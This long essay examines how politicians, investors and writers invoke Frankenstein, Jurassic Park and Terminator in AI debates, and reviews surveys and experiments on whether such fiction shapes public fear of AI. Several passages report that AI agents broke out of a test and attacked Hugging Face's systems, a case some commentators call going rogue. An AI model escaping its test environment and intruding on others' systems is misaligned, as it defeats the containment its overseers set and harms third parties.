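In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), a study of the belief that technology has slipped out of human control, the political theorist Langdon Winner treated Victor's flight from the creature as the centre of Shelley's novel. Victor makes something new, gives no thought to its place in the world, and then tries to forget it. Winner thought modern societies treated their inventions in much the same way, and that people who release a technology owe continuing attention to what it does and what it requires of others. He suggested that a community could disconnect a technology for a time to find out how dependent it had become. Butler had proposed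 something similar as a joke. Winner's reading is truer to the 1818 text than the version in which the creature escapes, because Victor never locked it up. It also gives makers something to do after release, whereas a warning against "playing God" applies only before they begin.

### Killer robots

In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. They wanted a treaty against weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Without assuming that such a weapon would rebel, they argued that it might mistake civilians for soldiers and that there might be nobody to hold responsible when it did.

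Critics still blamed films for the campaign's fears. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, noted on the blog Duck of Minerva that some had accused the campaign of "Hollywood paranoia". At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in 2014, the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who supports autonomous weapons, complained of "pathos" and "hype". Another expert began his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2*.

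Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, had already doubted that films caused the concern, since American fiction about armed robots is varied and often has no uprising in it. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading campaigners in depth and observed the campaign's main events. She found that science fiction had not driven the activists to take up the issue, but it did make it easier for people from different policy communities to talk to one another. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, she suggested that jokes about films might help by calming an ugly argument and reminding opponents that they belong to the same group of enthusiasts. She also found that journalists and independent bloggers supplied most of the science-fiction framing, and the campaign's own organisations much less of it.

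The interviews alone could not settle the question, because campaigners accused of watching too many films have good reason to play down the films' influence. Carpenter also observed the meetings, which partly guards against this bias. The organisations did draw on science fiction themselves. They chose the name "killer robots", and in 2014 the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, published a piece entitled "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". In a separate survey experiment, Carpenter and Young found that such films had no measurable effect on the general public's attitudes.

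### Musk's demon and the European Parliament

In October 2014 Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at MIT that with artificial intelligence "we are summoning the demon". He compared this to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon. In the same answer he suggested national and international oversight, and in December 2015 he helped found OpenAI. The image is a poor guide to what overseers should examine. The magician chooses only whether to summon a demon that already exists, while a company building AI also chooses the data, the reward, the tests and the customers.

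On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, by 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions according to its own summary. The preamble opens with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem and Čapek's robot as examples of how people have "fantasised" about building intelligent machines. SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), in the British legal press, asked whether the nineteenth or the twenty-first century had inspired the legislators.

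The joke was a little unfair. Members drew no warning from the list, and Pygmalion's story ends happily, with the sculptor marrying his statue. They did ask for people to keep control of intelligent machines at all times, but most of their requests were more mundane. They wanted a register of advanced robots, tests that one member state could carry out for all, a "black box" to record each robot's decisions, and clear rules on who pays for damage.

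The draft of May 2016 also drew on fiction. It said that until robots became self-aware, designers and operators must regard Asimov's Laws as addressed to them, because nobody could turn the Laws into machine code. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, a study commissioned by the Parliament's legal committee, Nevejans (2016) objected that Asimov wrote his Laws for robots and kept them vague to make better plots. The final version drops the remark about self-awareness but keeps the Laws.

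The draft also suggested making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", liable for the damage they cause. Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, blamed novels and films for this too. She argued that a company can be a legal person only because people act on its behalf. If people also act for a robot, the new status is pointless, and if nobody does, a machine without a will cannot take part in legal life. She thought insurance would compensate victims better. On her account, science fiction had led lawmakers to think too highly of robots, which is a different mistake from fearing them.

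She did think Western fear was real, and traced it to the Golem and its Romantic descendants. She claimed that people in the Far East feel no such fear, citing the Japanese comic *Astro Boy*, the Shinto belief that objects have souls, and a South Korean law on "intelligent robots", but none of these measures what people feel. She also warned that robots, if they one day became conscious, could become faster, cleverer and almost immortal, and that natural selection might then wipe out humanity. Butler's letter of 1863 made the same argument, except that he expected the machines to treat people kindly.

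Parliament kept electronic persons in the final resolution as a long-term possibility, but such a resolution can only ask the European Commission to propose a law. In April 2021 the Commission proposed an Artificial Intelligence Act that sorted systems by the risks of their uses, such as choosing job applicants or judging creditworthiness. The proposal placed the duties on the companies and public bodies that supply and use the systems, and did not include electronic persons.

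## Who invokes the stories in the current AI debate, and to argue for what?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called "AI's Jurassic Park Moment". Since then people have cited Jurassic Park or Frankenstein to argue for slowing AI down, for suing the companies that make it, and for letting those companies build as fast as they can. The scene a speaker picks usually predicts their conclusion better than the story does.

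### Arguments for restraint

Marcus warned that language models invent facts and that anyone could automate them to produce misinformation in bulk at almost no cost. He cited with approval the temporary ban on answers written with ChatGPT at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. He needs only one part of the film for this argument, Malcolm's complaint that the scientists never asked whether they should. Better fences would not help, because the harm he feared comes from people using the system as they please, not from its escape.

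Ian Hogarth, a British investor, wanted governments to slow the race towards what he called "God-like AI". In an essay for the *Financial Times* in April 2023, he suggested confining the most dangerous research to a sealed and heavily guarded facility, "the Island", and outlawing it everywhere else. He admitted that this might sound like Jurassic Park, but argued that governments could remove the profit motive, as they had at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. That would have dealt with the commercial pressures in Crichton's novel, but not with the frog DNA that let the dinosaurs breed. Two months later the British government put Hogarth in charge of a taskforce on AI, which grew into an institute that tests companies' models, though nobody has built the Island.

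Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at the AI company Anthropic, runs Palisade Research, which studies the dangers of AI systems. In September 2026, he compared rogue AI agents to the raptors in *Jurassic Park* on a celebrity news programme. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. According to TMZ's *A.I. Expert Jeffrey Ladish Compares Rogue Bots to 'Jurassic Park' Raptors* (2026), he said researchers were having a "clever girl" moment as agents worked out how to get round the fences. In Spielberg's film, the game warden says those words to a velociraptor that has ambushed him, just before it kills him. But the raptors are loose because the engineers have cut the power, not because the animals have outwitted a fence.

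Ladish was complaining about the companies. He thinks they could slow down but are still working towards systems that can build smarter AI. Hammond would have illustrated this better than a raptor. TMZ's closing line, that the film "was supposed to be a warning, not a business plan", is closer to Ladish's point than his own comparison was.

*AI 시대 인간을 향한 200년 전 고전의 경고*, a 2026 essay on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, draws a similar lesson from *Frankenstein*. At the end of the novel, Robert Walton, the Arctic explorer who has taken Victor aboard, gives up on reaching the pole and turns his ship towards home. The essayist concludes that some knowledge and some technology should sink beneath the ice. Shelley's ending is less decided, because Walton turns back only at his crew's insistence and resents it. The dying Victor warns him against ambition, but then wonders why he is saying so,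 since "another may succeed".

### Legislators in late 2026

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, cast Frankenstein, the maker, as the person raising the alarm. Hale (2026), in *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'*, reported his remark in mid-September, when American lawmakers were trying to agree on AI rules before the November elections. Days earlier, one such maker, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, had resigned and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

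A scene in the novel fits Gallego's remark. After years of silence, Victor takes his story to a magistrate in Geneva and demands a manhunt. Swissinfo's *Frankenstein* recounts that the magistrate seems shaken but says he is powerless, because the creature appears to have powers that would defeat all his efforts. Two months after that remark, Gallego said something similar about Congress. The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* quotes him as saying that the way the two houses are set up "cannot match the speed of it".

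Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, invoked Frankenstein on television on 29 November. CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"* quotes him on "what the creators are calling a Frankenstein problem", by which he meant that the product had got ahead of the people who made it. He did not name a creator who had called it that. The company heads quoted in the press that autumn used other images. Meta's AI chief warned against a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, compared AI to magic.

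Fitzpatrick wanted an international agreement, mainly because of competition. He argued that AI companies know they need rules but will not adopt them alone, because a competitor without rules would then win, and that American companies face the same problem with China. Justice Brandeis described much the same problem when states competed to offer companies the loosest laws. Crichton's novel can illustrate it because InGen has a competitor, but Shelley's can't, because Victor has no rivals and could stop whenever he liked.

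### Makers who walk away

Guillermo del Toro's film of *Frankenstein* reached cinemas in October 2025 and Netflix the next month. WBUR's *What can 'Frankenstein' teach us about AI?* (2025) replayed a clip of an interview in which he said he wanted Victor's arrogance to be "similar in some ways to the tech bros", who create things without considering the consequences. He added that he worried less about artificial intelligence than about "natural stupidity". He proposed no policy and soon moved on to how badly people raise their children.

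Other writers turned his theme into a lesson for AI companies. *Fight AI's Frankenstein fate* (2025), an opinion piece in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, argued that people have misread Shelley as saying "don't create dangerous things", when her real warning is "don't walk away from what you create". Kelly McKinney, writing in the *Chicago Tribune* in December 2025, agreed that Victor's fault was abandonment and wanted people to settle AI's purpose and limits now. In November 2026, Nick Patricca wrote in *Time to rein in our Frankenstein monster* (2026), a column for the Chicago newspaper *Windy City Times*, "We are Victor now." Later that month, Joseph Luzzi's *TIME* essay *AI's Frankenstein Moment* (2026) recommended the novel to help people understand and address AI.

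Langdon Winner read *Frankenstein* in essentially this way in 1977, and the reading is partly convenient for AI companies. If the important choice comes after creation, nobody needs to ask whether to build the thing at all. A company can also reply that, unlike Victor, it has not abandoned its creation, since it runs its models on servers it controls, updates them and charges for their use. The accusation of abandonment is stronger when it concerns people the company has stopped thinking about, such as workers who lose their jobs. Modern Diplomacy's *Makers Without Mercy* (2025) makes this form of the accusation when it criticizes creators who step back from the consequences of what they build.

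Some writers who start from the question of responsibility end up calling for restraint. A writer for Independent Australia, an online journal, concluded from Shelley's novel that regulators must act before harm occurs and that faster innovation is not always better. The novel doesn't settle who should answer for the deaths. Swissinfo points out that no court convicts Victor or the creature for the creature's crimes.

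Vivek Wadhwa, a technology entrepreneur, used Jurassic Park in the Hindustan Times in October 2026 to argue that the makers of AI are responsible for what it does. He stressed that the dinosaurs never became evil, but did things their makers had not anticipated, and that the makers had overrated their safeguards. He explained the break-outs by AI agents the same way. He wrote that the people running the tests had disabled safeguards, rewarded agents for breaking rules and failed to isolate the systems completely, so talk of agents "going rogue" blamed the product for its makers' recklessness. He was also alarmed that Anthropic had built a biology laboratory and was developing ways for agents to operate scientific equipment.

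Wadhwa thought it would be impossibly expensive for officials to watch everything AI systems do. He wanted companies to pay for harm as other manufacturers do, and he wanted executives who knowingly ignore documented dangers to lose the legal protection a company normally gives them. He argued that India should let its citizens sue foreign AI companies in Indian courts regardless of the terms of service, and should make those companies keep enough assets or insurance in the country to pay.

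In Spielberg's film, a worker's family is suing Hammond's company for $20 million, and the company's nervous investors and insurers insist on the inspection that brings the experts to the island. Liability makes Hammond let outsiders in, but only after a man has died. A company also cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns, so Wadhwa's demand for insurance may matter as much as the right to sue.

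The argument for liability doesn't depend on either story. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, demanded liability at a hearing on 30 September 2026, comparing the case to that of any corporation that sells a faulty product (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). His subcommittee had nevertheless called the hearing "Rogue AI", the kind of phrase Wadhwa objects to.

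### "The plot of many films"

Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, cited Frankenstein to dismiss the fear that our inventions will destroy us. In his essay "Why AI Will Save the World" (June 2023), he traced that fear from the myth of Prometheus through Shelley's novel to the *Terminator* pictures that newspapers print beside stories about AI. He argued that AI is not a living thing that evolved to fight for survival and will not come alive "any more than your toaster will", so governments should let companies build it as fast as they can.

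Andreessen described *Frankenstein* as a tale in which a technology for eternal life rises up to destroy us. In Shelley's novel, the creature wants a companion and murders people to punish one man. Andreessen's argument is a good reply to the stock version of the story. It doesn't answer Norbert Wiener's example of the bottle factory, which ruins its owner without wanting anything, or Marcus's warning about people using the software.

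James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, made a similar argument after the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. In CSIS's *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that AI waking up and taking over the world "has been the plot of many films over the last century" and deserved a high degree of scepticism. He compared the fear to the witchcraft panics of the seventeenth century, which many educated people endorsed. He thought governments were writing rules for predicted rather than actual harm, and that these rules would discourage small companies in particular from entering the field.

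The witchcraft comparison is a fair warning against believing something because eminent people do. But the films aren't evidence either way, since film-makers also make many films about real dangers, such as epidemics and shipwrecks. Lewis's stronger point was that nobody had yet seen the harm the rules were meant to prevent. The attack on Hugging Face has since weakened that point, though the attack fell far short of a takeover of the world.

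By contrast, RedState's conservative column *A Few Stray 'Terminators' Are Worth Blocking Leftists* (September 2026) accepts killer robots in its headline, at least as a joke, if that is what it takes to block the left. The column opposed Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would suspend AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The columnist repeated a suspicion, which Lewis had also mentioned, that the AI companies themselves want rules because they can afford the fines and new competitors can't.

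### The monster as a distraction

Alberto Garzón, a former Spanish government minister, argues that the Frankenstein story protects AI companies. In *Have we lost control over AI?* (September 2026), he calls Frankenstein's monster "a convenient story" that distracts people from the doctor. A 2023 *Boston Globe* article made a similar complaint. Garzón finds it odd that the people who warn that AI may kill everyone are also the ones who profit most from building it. He believes the engineers are sincere, but argues that people who warn of such a danger also tell investors how powerful the product is. He points out that AI companies' share prices have risen through years of these warnings.

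Garzón argues that the warnings make sense only if AI has escaped its designers' control. He denies that it has, because people provide its equipment, permissions and objectives. He concludes that a small minority has controlled AI all along, and that the remedy is to limit this minority's power.

He overstates how much people control when he writes that they program all of an AI system's internal objectives in advance. A company that trains a language model can decide where the model runs and still fail to predict what it will do. His conclusion still holds, because he also argues that whoever deploys a system without controls is responsible for its unforeseen behaviour. The share prices are weaker evidence, since growing sales would also have raised them. Anthropic, whose staff and leaders have given some of the best-known warnings, did not offer shares to the public until late November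 2026.

Garzón and Patricca both want people to look at Victor Frankenstein. Patricca tells the story to draw attention to him, while Garzón distrusts it because he thinks most listeners picture only the monster.

A writer from the FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how people talk about social problems, extended the criticism to supporters of regulation. The writer complained in The Contrarian that policymakers had discussed the Hugging Face agents as if they were characters in *Terminator 2*, with emotions and motives. The writer argued that people who think this way look for ways to keep the agents out or punish them, when they should be examining the companies. The writer also objected to politicians describing AI as unstoppable, because listeners may decide that regulating it is pointless. Nisbet's account of the "runaway" frame allows for the same resignation.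 Gallego and Fitzpatrick are at least partial counterexamples, since both spoke of Frankenstein and still asked for rules.

| Speaker | Date | Story | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus | December 2022 | Jurassic Park | Act against machine-made misinformation |
| Ian Hogarth | April 2023 | Jurassic Park | Slow the race and move risky work to a public facility |
| Marc Andreessen | June 2023 | Frankenstein | Build as fast as possible |
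| Guillermo del Toro | October 2025 | Frankenstein | Technology founders ignore consequences |
| Kelly McKinney | December 2025 | Frankenstein | Settle AI's purpose and limits now |
| Ruben Gallego | September 2026 | Frankenstein | Congress should set rules |
| Jeffrey Ladish | September 2026 | Jurassic Park | Companies should slow down |
| Alberto Garzón | September 2026 | Frankenstein | Limit the owners' power |
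| Vivek Wadhwa | October 2026 | Jurassic Park | Make companies pay for harm |
| Nick Patricca | November 2026 | Frankenstein | Makers must not walk away |
| Joseph Luzzi | November 2026 | Frankenstein | The novel can help people address AI |
| Brian Fitzpatrick | November 2026 | Frankenstein | Agree international rules |

Everyone in the table who cites Jurassic Park wants more caution. Some who cite Frankenstein do too, but Andreessen cites it to dismiss fears about AI. The sample is small, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. Andreessen replies that AI is not alive and wants nothing, which is a weak answer to Jurassic Park, where the animals only feed and breed and their maker is already a company.

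### Why speakers reach for fiction

In the spring of 2023 the cryptographer Matthew Green complained that people worried about AI seemed either to have manageable concerns about bias or to have seen *The Terminator* too many times. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, replied that this was to be expected. People judge an unfamiliar problem by the examples that come to mind most easily, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. New technology has never ended the world, so there are few real examples, and vivid fictional ones take their place. Drezner added that, according to research, people do not process fiction and non-fiction in fundamentally different ways. He was surprised only that experts did not cite films more often.

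Drezner's examples included Hogarth and the rapper Snoop Dogg. Snoop Dogg had heard that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, thought AI was unsafe, and he asked whether we were in a movie. The best real-world comparison Drezner could find was "gain-of-function" research, in which biologists make a microbe more dangerous in order to study it.

Drezner's explanation suits 2023 better than 2026. If people used fiction only because they lacked real cases, they should have used it less after the attack on Hugging Face. Yet Fitzpatrick mentioned a cyber attack by AI agents alongside his "Frankenstein problem", so he used the story even though he had a real case. Some real comparisons were also available in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a statement comparing the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Drezner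 could fairly answer that the Hugging Face attack was not the end of the world, and that people still have no real example of that.

Two science communication researchers at the Australian National University argued in The Conversation in April 2026 that warnings about AI spread so widely partly because they match plots people already know. They named Hinton and two writers on AI risk, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but stressed that such arguments rest on technical and philosophical work.

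They also described a case of fiction drawing attention to real research. Scientists noticed more public interest in fungal disease after the television series *The Last of Us*, in which a fungus turns people into something like zombies. Human body heat protects people from most fungi, but the series led some specialists to examine whether that protection could fail. Experts warn that climate change and farm fungicides are helping fungi adapt to higher temperatures.

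That example shows that a story can draw attention to a problem. To show that warnings about AI spread because they match a plot, someone would have to compare them with equally serious warnings that match no plot. Marcus's warning about cheap misinformation matched no famous monster story, yet misinformation became one of the most common worries about language models.

Guillermo del Toro's *Frankenstein* gave journalists an occasion to write about the story and AI. WBUR's programme, McKinney's column and the pieces in The Star and Modern Diplomacy all appeared between the end of October and December 2025, and all discuss the film. Every's *Frankenstein Is Not Your AI Metaphor* (2025), from the same weeks, opens with its writer admitting that they reached for "the AI take" when they saw the trailer, before watching the film.

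## Do the stories make people more afraid of AI, and of the wrong things?

Researchers in Britain and the United States have found plenty of worry about AI, but little evidence that films and novels cause it. They have mostly asked about stories with robots or computers, above all *The Terminator*, and hardly ever about *Frankenstein* or *Jurassic Park*, so their findings apply to those two only indirectly. Much of the research also dates from before ChatGPT, when few people had used a system that could hold a conversation.

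### The Royal Society's claim

The best-known version of the charge comes from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge. They held four workshops in 2017 and 2018 with more than 150 people, including AI researchers, film scholars, journalists and politicians. The Royal Society's write-up, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, warns that "false fears may misdirect public debate".

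According to the write-up, most people know little about how AI works, so they take their expectations from the products they use and the stories they hear. The popular stories dwell on humanlike robots and machine uprisings, which the write-up places decades or centuries away. It argues that talk about those machines crowds out existing problems, such as biased decisions, lost privacy and fragile digital infrastructure, which are harder to turn into a good story. Politicians respond to the popular fears because they or their voters hold them. They may then write rules that stifle useful work, or spend time regulating something that will never need it.

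Some workshop participants, however, said that fear of nuclear power had helped its engineers make safety part of their culture, and the write-up acknowledges that extreme fear can have benefits. It also describes hype as a danger, because people who expect too much of a technology may stop trusting the experts who promoted it.

The write-up of the Royal Society's *AI narratives* project records what experts said in discussion, and nobody at the workshops measured how stories affect audiences. The claim that stories make people fear the wrong things also depends on a forecast, since a fear is false only if the thing feared is unlikely. Some fears that looked far-fetched in 2018 look less so now that AI agents have broken into a company's computers. The Society has archived the project's page with a warning that it may not represent the Society's current position.

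An analysis of subtitles from a very large collection of films, described in the write-up, found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI. Members of the public had raised the same theme when the Society brought them together with scientists to discuss machine learning. Films may have taught them to worry about control, but film-makers may equally be drawing on a worry audiences already had.

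### How a story could change what people believe

Daniel Drezner pointed to the simplest mechanism, which is that people are swayed by examples that come easily to mind. In his 2007 essay "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to people who open a discussion of AI with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as if the film were a record of something that had happened. A forecaster can divide the probability among several outcomes, but a storyteller has to choose one and fill in every detail. Yudkowsky added that even people who don't believe the story may start from it and adjust their expectations too little.

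The stock escape story includes at least five claims, among them that there is a single creature and that it has a will of its own. If each claim had an even chance of being true of AI, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true would be about 3% (0.5⁵). A vivid film makes the combination feel much more likely than that. AI could still be dangerous, because a disaster could happen in other ways. Yudkowsky was criticising a way of arguing that AI is dangerous, but he thinks advanced AI could well kill everyone.

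Another possible mechanism is absorption. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) had people read a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed the readers were, the closer their beliefs came to those the story implied. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference.

George Gerbner, a communication researcher, proposed a slower process called cultivation, in which long exposure to the same kind of media shapes beliefs. In the 1970s he and his colleagues found that people who watched a lot of television gave higher estimates of their chance of meeting violence. Critics replied that heavy viewers were also more likely to live in dangerous neighbourhoods, which would give them good reason to expect violence.

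These mechanisms lead to different predictions. If the fear comes from easily remembered examples, reminding people of a film just before asking them about AI should make them more fearful. If it comes from absorption, the effect should be strongest in people who find the films convincing. If it comes from cultivation, heavy viewers should be more fearful than light viewers, and a single reminder may have no effect.

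Cultivation also requires people to see the same thing repeatedly, and they may see fewer robots than critics suppose. The Royal Society's write-up calls the Terminator the "image of choice" for many British news outlets when they discuss AI safety. But *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* analysed 818 images from six German print publications in 2019 and 2022–23 and found more pictures of people than of robots. Both could be right, since the German study covered articles about AI in general, most of which are not about safety.

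### What people said before ChatGPT

*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, reports an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the British population. Respondents who had heard of AI read eight short predictions, four meant as hopes and four as fears. They said whether they had heard each prediction before, rated it from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and then rated it again for likelihood. The researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as concern, and scores of 8 to 10 as excitement on the first rating or as thinking the prediction likely on the second.

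| What AI might do | Had heard this | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make us over-reliant and replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Please us so well that we prefer it to people | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
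| Let us live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

The prediction about computers becoming more powerful than us comes closest to an escape story, and almost half of the respondents found it worrying. It includes no rebellion or escape, though, so someone could worry about it while imagining computers that quietly run the economy. More people worried about the two predictions in which AI takes the place of other human beings. The researchers acknowledge that the wording of those two overlapped by mistake, so the difference in worry between them means little.

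Only 14 people mentioned fiction when describing AI in their own words, and none named *Frankenstein* or *Jurassic Park*. Cave and colleagues thought this was too few to draw conclusions from, and they had not asked how many films people watched. A quarter of the descriptions mentioned robots. Films may partly explain this, but so could news about factories.

The survey is also relevant to the resignation that Gamson and Modigliani noticed in people who use the "runaway" frame. About 62% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. One wrote that it was "out of the bottle now", but others said that companies and politicians never listened to them, or that they were too old for anyone to ask. Respondents felt unable to influence AI whichever of the eight predictions they had heard before.

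Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020 for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*. When asked what AI can do, 624 people ticked replacing human jobs, 532 ticked surveilling people, and 228 ticked taking over the world. People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to tick a takeover. *The Terminator*'s portrayal of AI seemed realistic to 35% of respondents and unrealistic to 49%.

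In focus groups the team had run beforehand, only one participant thought a doomsday realistic. That person expected an AI that was very clever in one way and "extremely stupid in another" to destroy the world by accident while trying to optimise some product. This scenario resembles Norbert Wiener's bottle factory example more than *Terminator 2*, although the researchers had just shown the group clips from the film.

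In March 2020 another American team asked 1,936 people for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022, *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*). About 13% described AI as dangerous or out of control, but only 56 people, or 3%, mentioned a takeover or the end of the world. About 11% mentioned science fiction, and 35 of those named *The Terminator* or its computer network, Skynet.

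The team also coded 114 American news stories about AI from the same year. Of these, 55% presented AI as progress and 33% as a danger, while 13% of the public described it as a danger and 9% as progress. So people were not simply repeating the news. People who watched more science fiction were no more likely to describe AI as a danger, which counts against films as the explanation. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (2021) attributes public thinking partly to talk of robots taking over, but also to deeper assumptions about intelligence, humanity and technology.

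### Do people who watch more science fiction fear AI more?

In August 2020 the University of Delaware announced that 67% of Americans who often watch science fiction wanted to do more to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who don't watch it. Paul Brewer, one of the researchers, found this fascinating because the films often portray AI negatively. The difference looks like strong evidence against the claim that the films frighten people.

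These percentages don't account for the many other ways in which people who watch a lot of science fiction differ from people who don't. Frequent viewers may already be more interested in technology, or more likely to be men, who were more favourable to AI in this survey. Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,205 of the original respondents again in September and October 2020 and tested whether viewing habits in March predicted a change in attitude, after allowing for age, sex, education, income, politics and several other factors.

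The researchers measured attitudes on a scale from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support). Each step up in science-fiction viewing went with a rise of 0.02 points, so the most frequent viewers would have gained about 0.06 points more than the least frequent. The margin of error was larger than that, so the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero. Science-fiction viewing on its own seems to have made people neither more supportive of AI nor more afraid of it.

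Brewer and colleagues did find differences when they looked at combinations of habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, their model predicted a score of 2.89 for regular science-fiction viewers and 2.30 for people who didn't watch it. Among science-fiction fans, it predicted 1.77 for those who often talked about technology with friends or family and 2.65 for those who never did. The researchers suggest that upbeat news made the friendly robots more believable, and that menacing robots were more interesting to talk about. Both explanations are guesses, because the researchers asked how often people talked about technology, not what they said. Adding all the combinations to the model raised the share of variation it explained from 48.5% to only 49.3%.

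People who watch science fiction can also hold favourable and fearful opinions at once. In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,035 Americans about programs that generate images. Viewers of science fiction were more likely to support AI art, but also more likely to believe that the programs would take artists' jobs and steal their styles. Perhaps the viewers had thought more about the subject.

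Nader and colleagues compared people who found AI on screen realistic with people who didn't. The first group were much more likely to think they could become fond of an AI (42% against 15%, leaving out those with no opinion) and more likely to be optimistic about its future. They were less likely to select job losses (54% against 69%) or surveillance (45% against 59%) as problems. This might mean that films draw attention away from everyday problems, as the Royal Society's write-up feared. But the films didn't necessarily cause the difference, because someone who already expects a warm relationship with a machine will find *Her*, a film in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system, more realistic.

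The same paper is often cited for the claim that people who find film robots realistic are more likely to expect a takeover. It reports that people who found the films realistic were 1.3 times more likely to think that AI could take over the world, with a p-value of 0.005. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if there were no real difference. But the paper's counts are 108 of 455 people (24%) in one group and 33 of 175 (19%) in the other. A standard test on those numbers gives a p-value of about 0.19, which is too high to rule out chance. The differences over jobs and surveillance hold up much better.

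### What happened when researchers ran experiments

Experiments can separate the effect of stories from people's viewing habits, because researchers decide at random who sees what. Charli Carpenter, who had interviewed the campaigners against killer robots, and her colleague Kevin Young tested whether science fiction was behind public opposition to such weapons. As they explained on Good Authority, a political science site, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered this before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so that they had the films fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards. Carpenter and Young also tested whether people disliked the weapons more when the question used the term "killer robots".

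Neither the name nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen many of the films were more opposed to the weapons, and the gap was wider when the film questions came first. The order of the questions was random, so the reminder probably did affect these fans. But the researchers could not randomize how many films people had seen, and fans may have disliked such weapons for other reasons. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their opposition, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. Carpenter and Young concluded that the public's fear was mainly a response to the weapons themselves.

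In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and Paintsil (2021) used a national survey to test how text and pictures affect support for AI. Some participants read a description of AI as social progress, and others read one that presented it as a Pandora's box. Participants also saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films, or no picture. Those who read about social progress supported AI more than those who read about a Pandora's box, but the pictures did not influence opinion. Brewer and colleagues later reported that support was lowest among people who saw a menacing film character next to a threatening description. A picture of Skynet may therefore strengthen a warning, but there is little sign that it frightens people by itself.

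A story can also make people less uneasy. In an experiment published in 2015, Martina Mara and Markus Appel introduced about seventy people to Telenoid, a small robot with a simplified human face and stumps for limbs. Those who first read a short science-fiction story found the robot less eerie than those who read a factual leaflet or nothing. The psychologists reasoned that the story helped people make sense of a strange object.

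All these experiments involve brief exposure, but cultivation is supposed to take years. They also lack a group of people who have never come across the stories. The Hungarian researchers Lilla Vicsek and Robert Pinter interviewed a student who told them, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." If the film has reached people who never watched it, comparing viewers with non-viewers will underestimate its influence. Reminding people of the film may also have no effect because they already have it in mind. The experiments are good evidence that a single film reference doesn't cause panic, but they are much weaker evidence about the effect of growing up with such films.

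### Since ChatGPT

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest, 30 before the release of ChatGPT and a different 30 in 2024 and 2025. The researchers asked the students to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and, separately, what they actually expected. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without being asked about it directly. Eight said that it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had referred to it.

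The students found bad futures easier to describe than good ones, a difference the researchers call an "imagination gap". They talked fluently about uprisings and machine dictatorships, and some named a film and assumed the interviewer would know the rest. Their descriptions of good futures were brief and modest, with better health care and robots to do the dishes. Most students didn't expect the bad futures to come true as the films showed them. Two thought science fiction highly realistic, six thought it entirely unrealistic, and the typical student thought the films exaggerated a real problem. Many placed the worst scenarios 100 or 200 years away.

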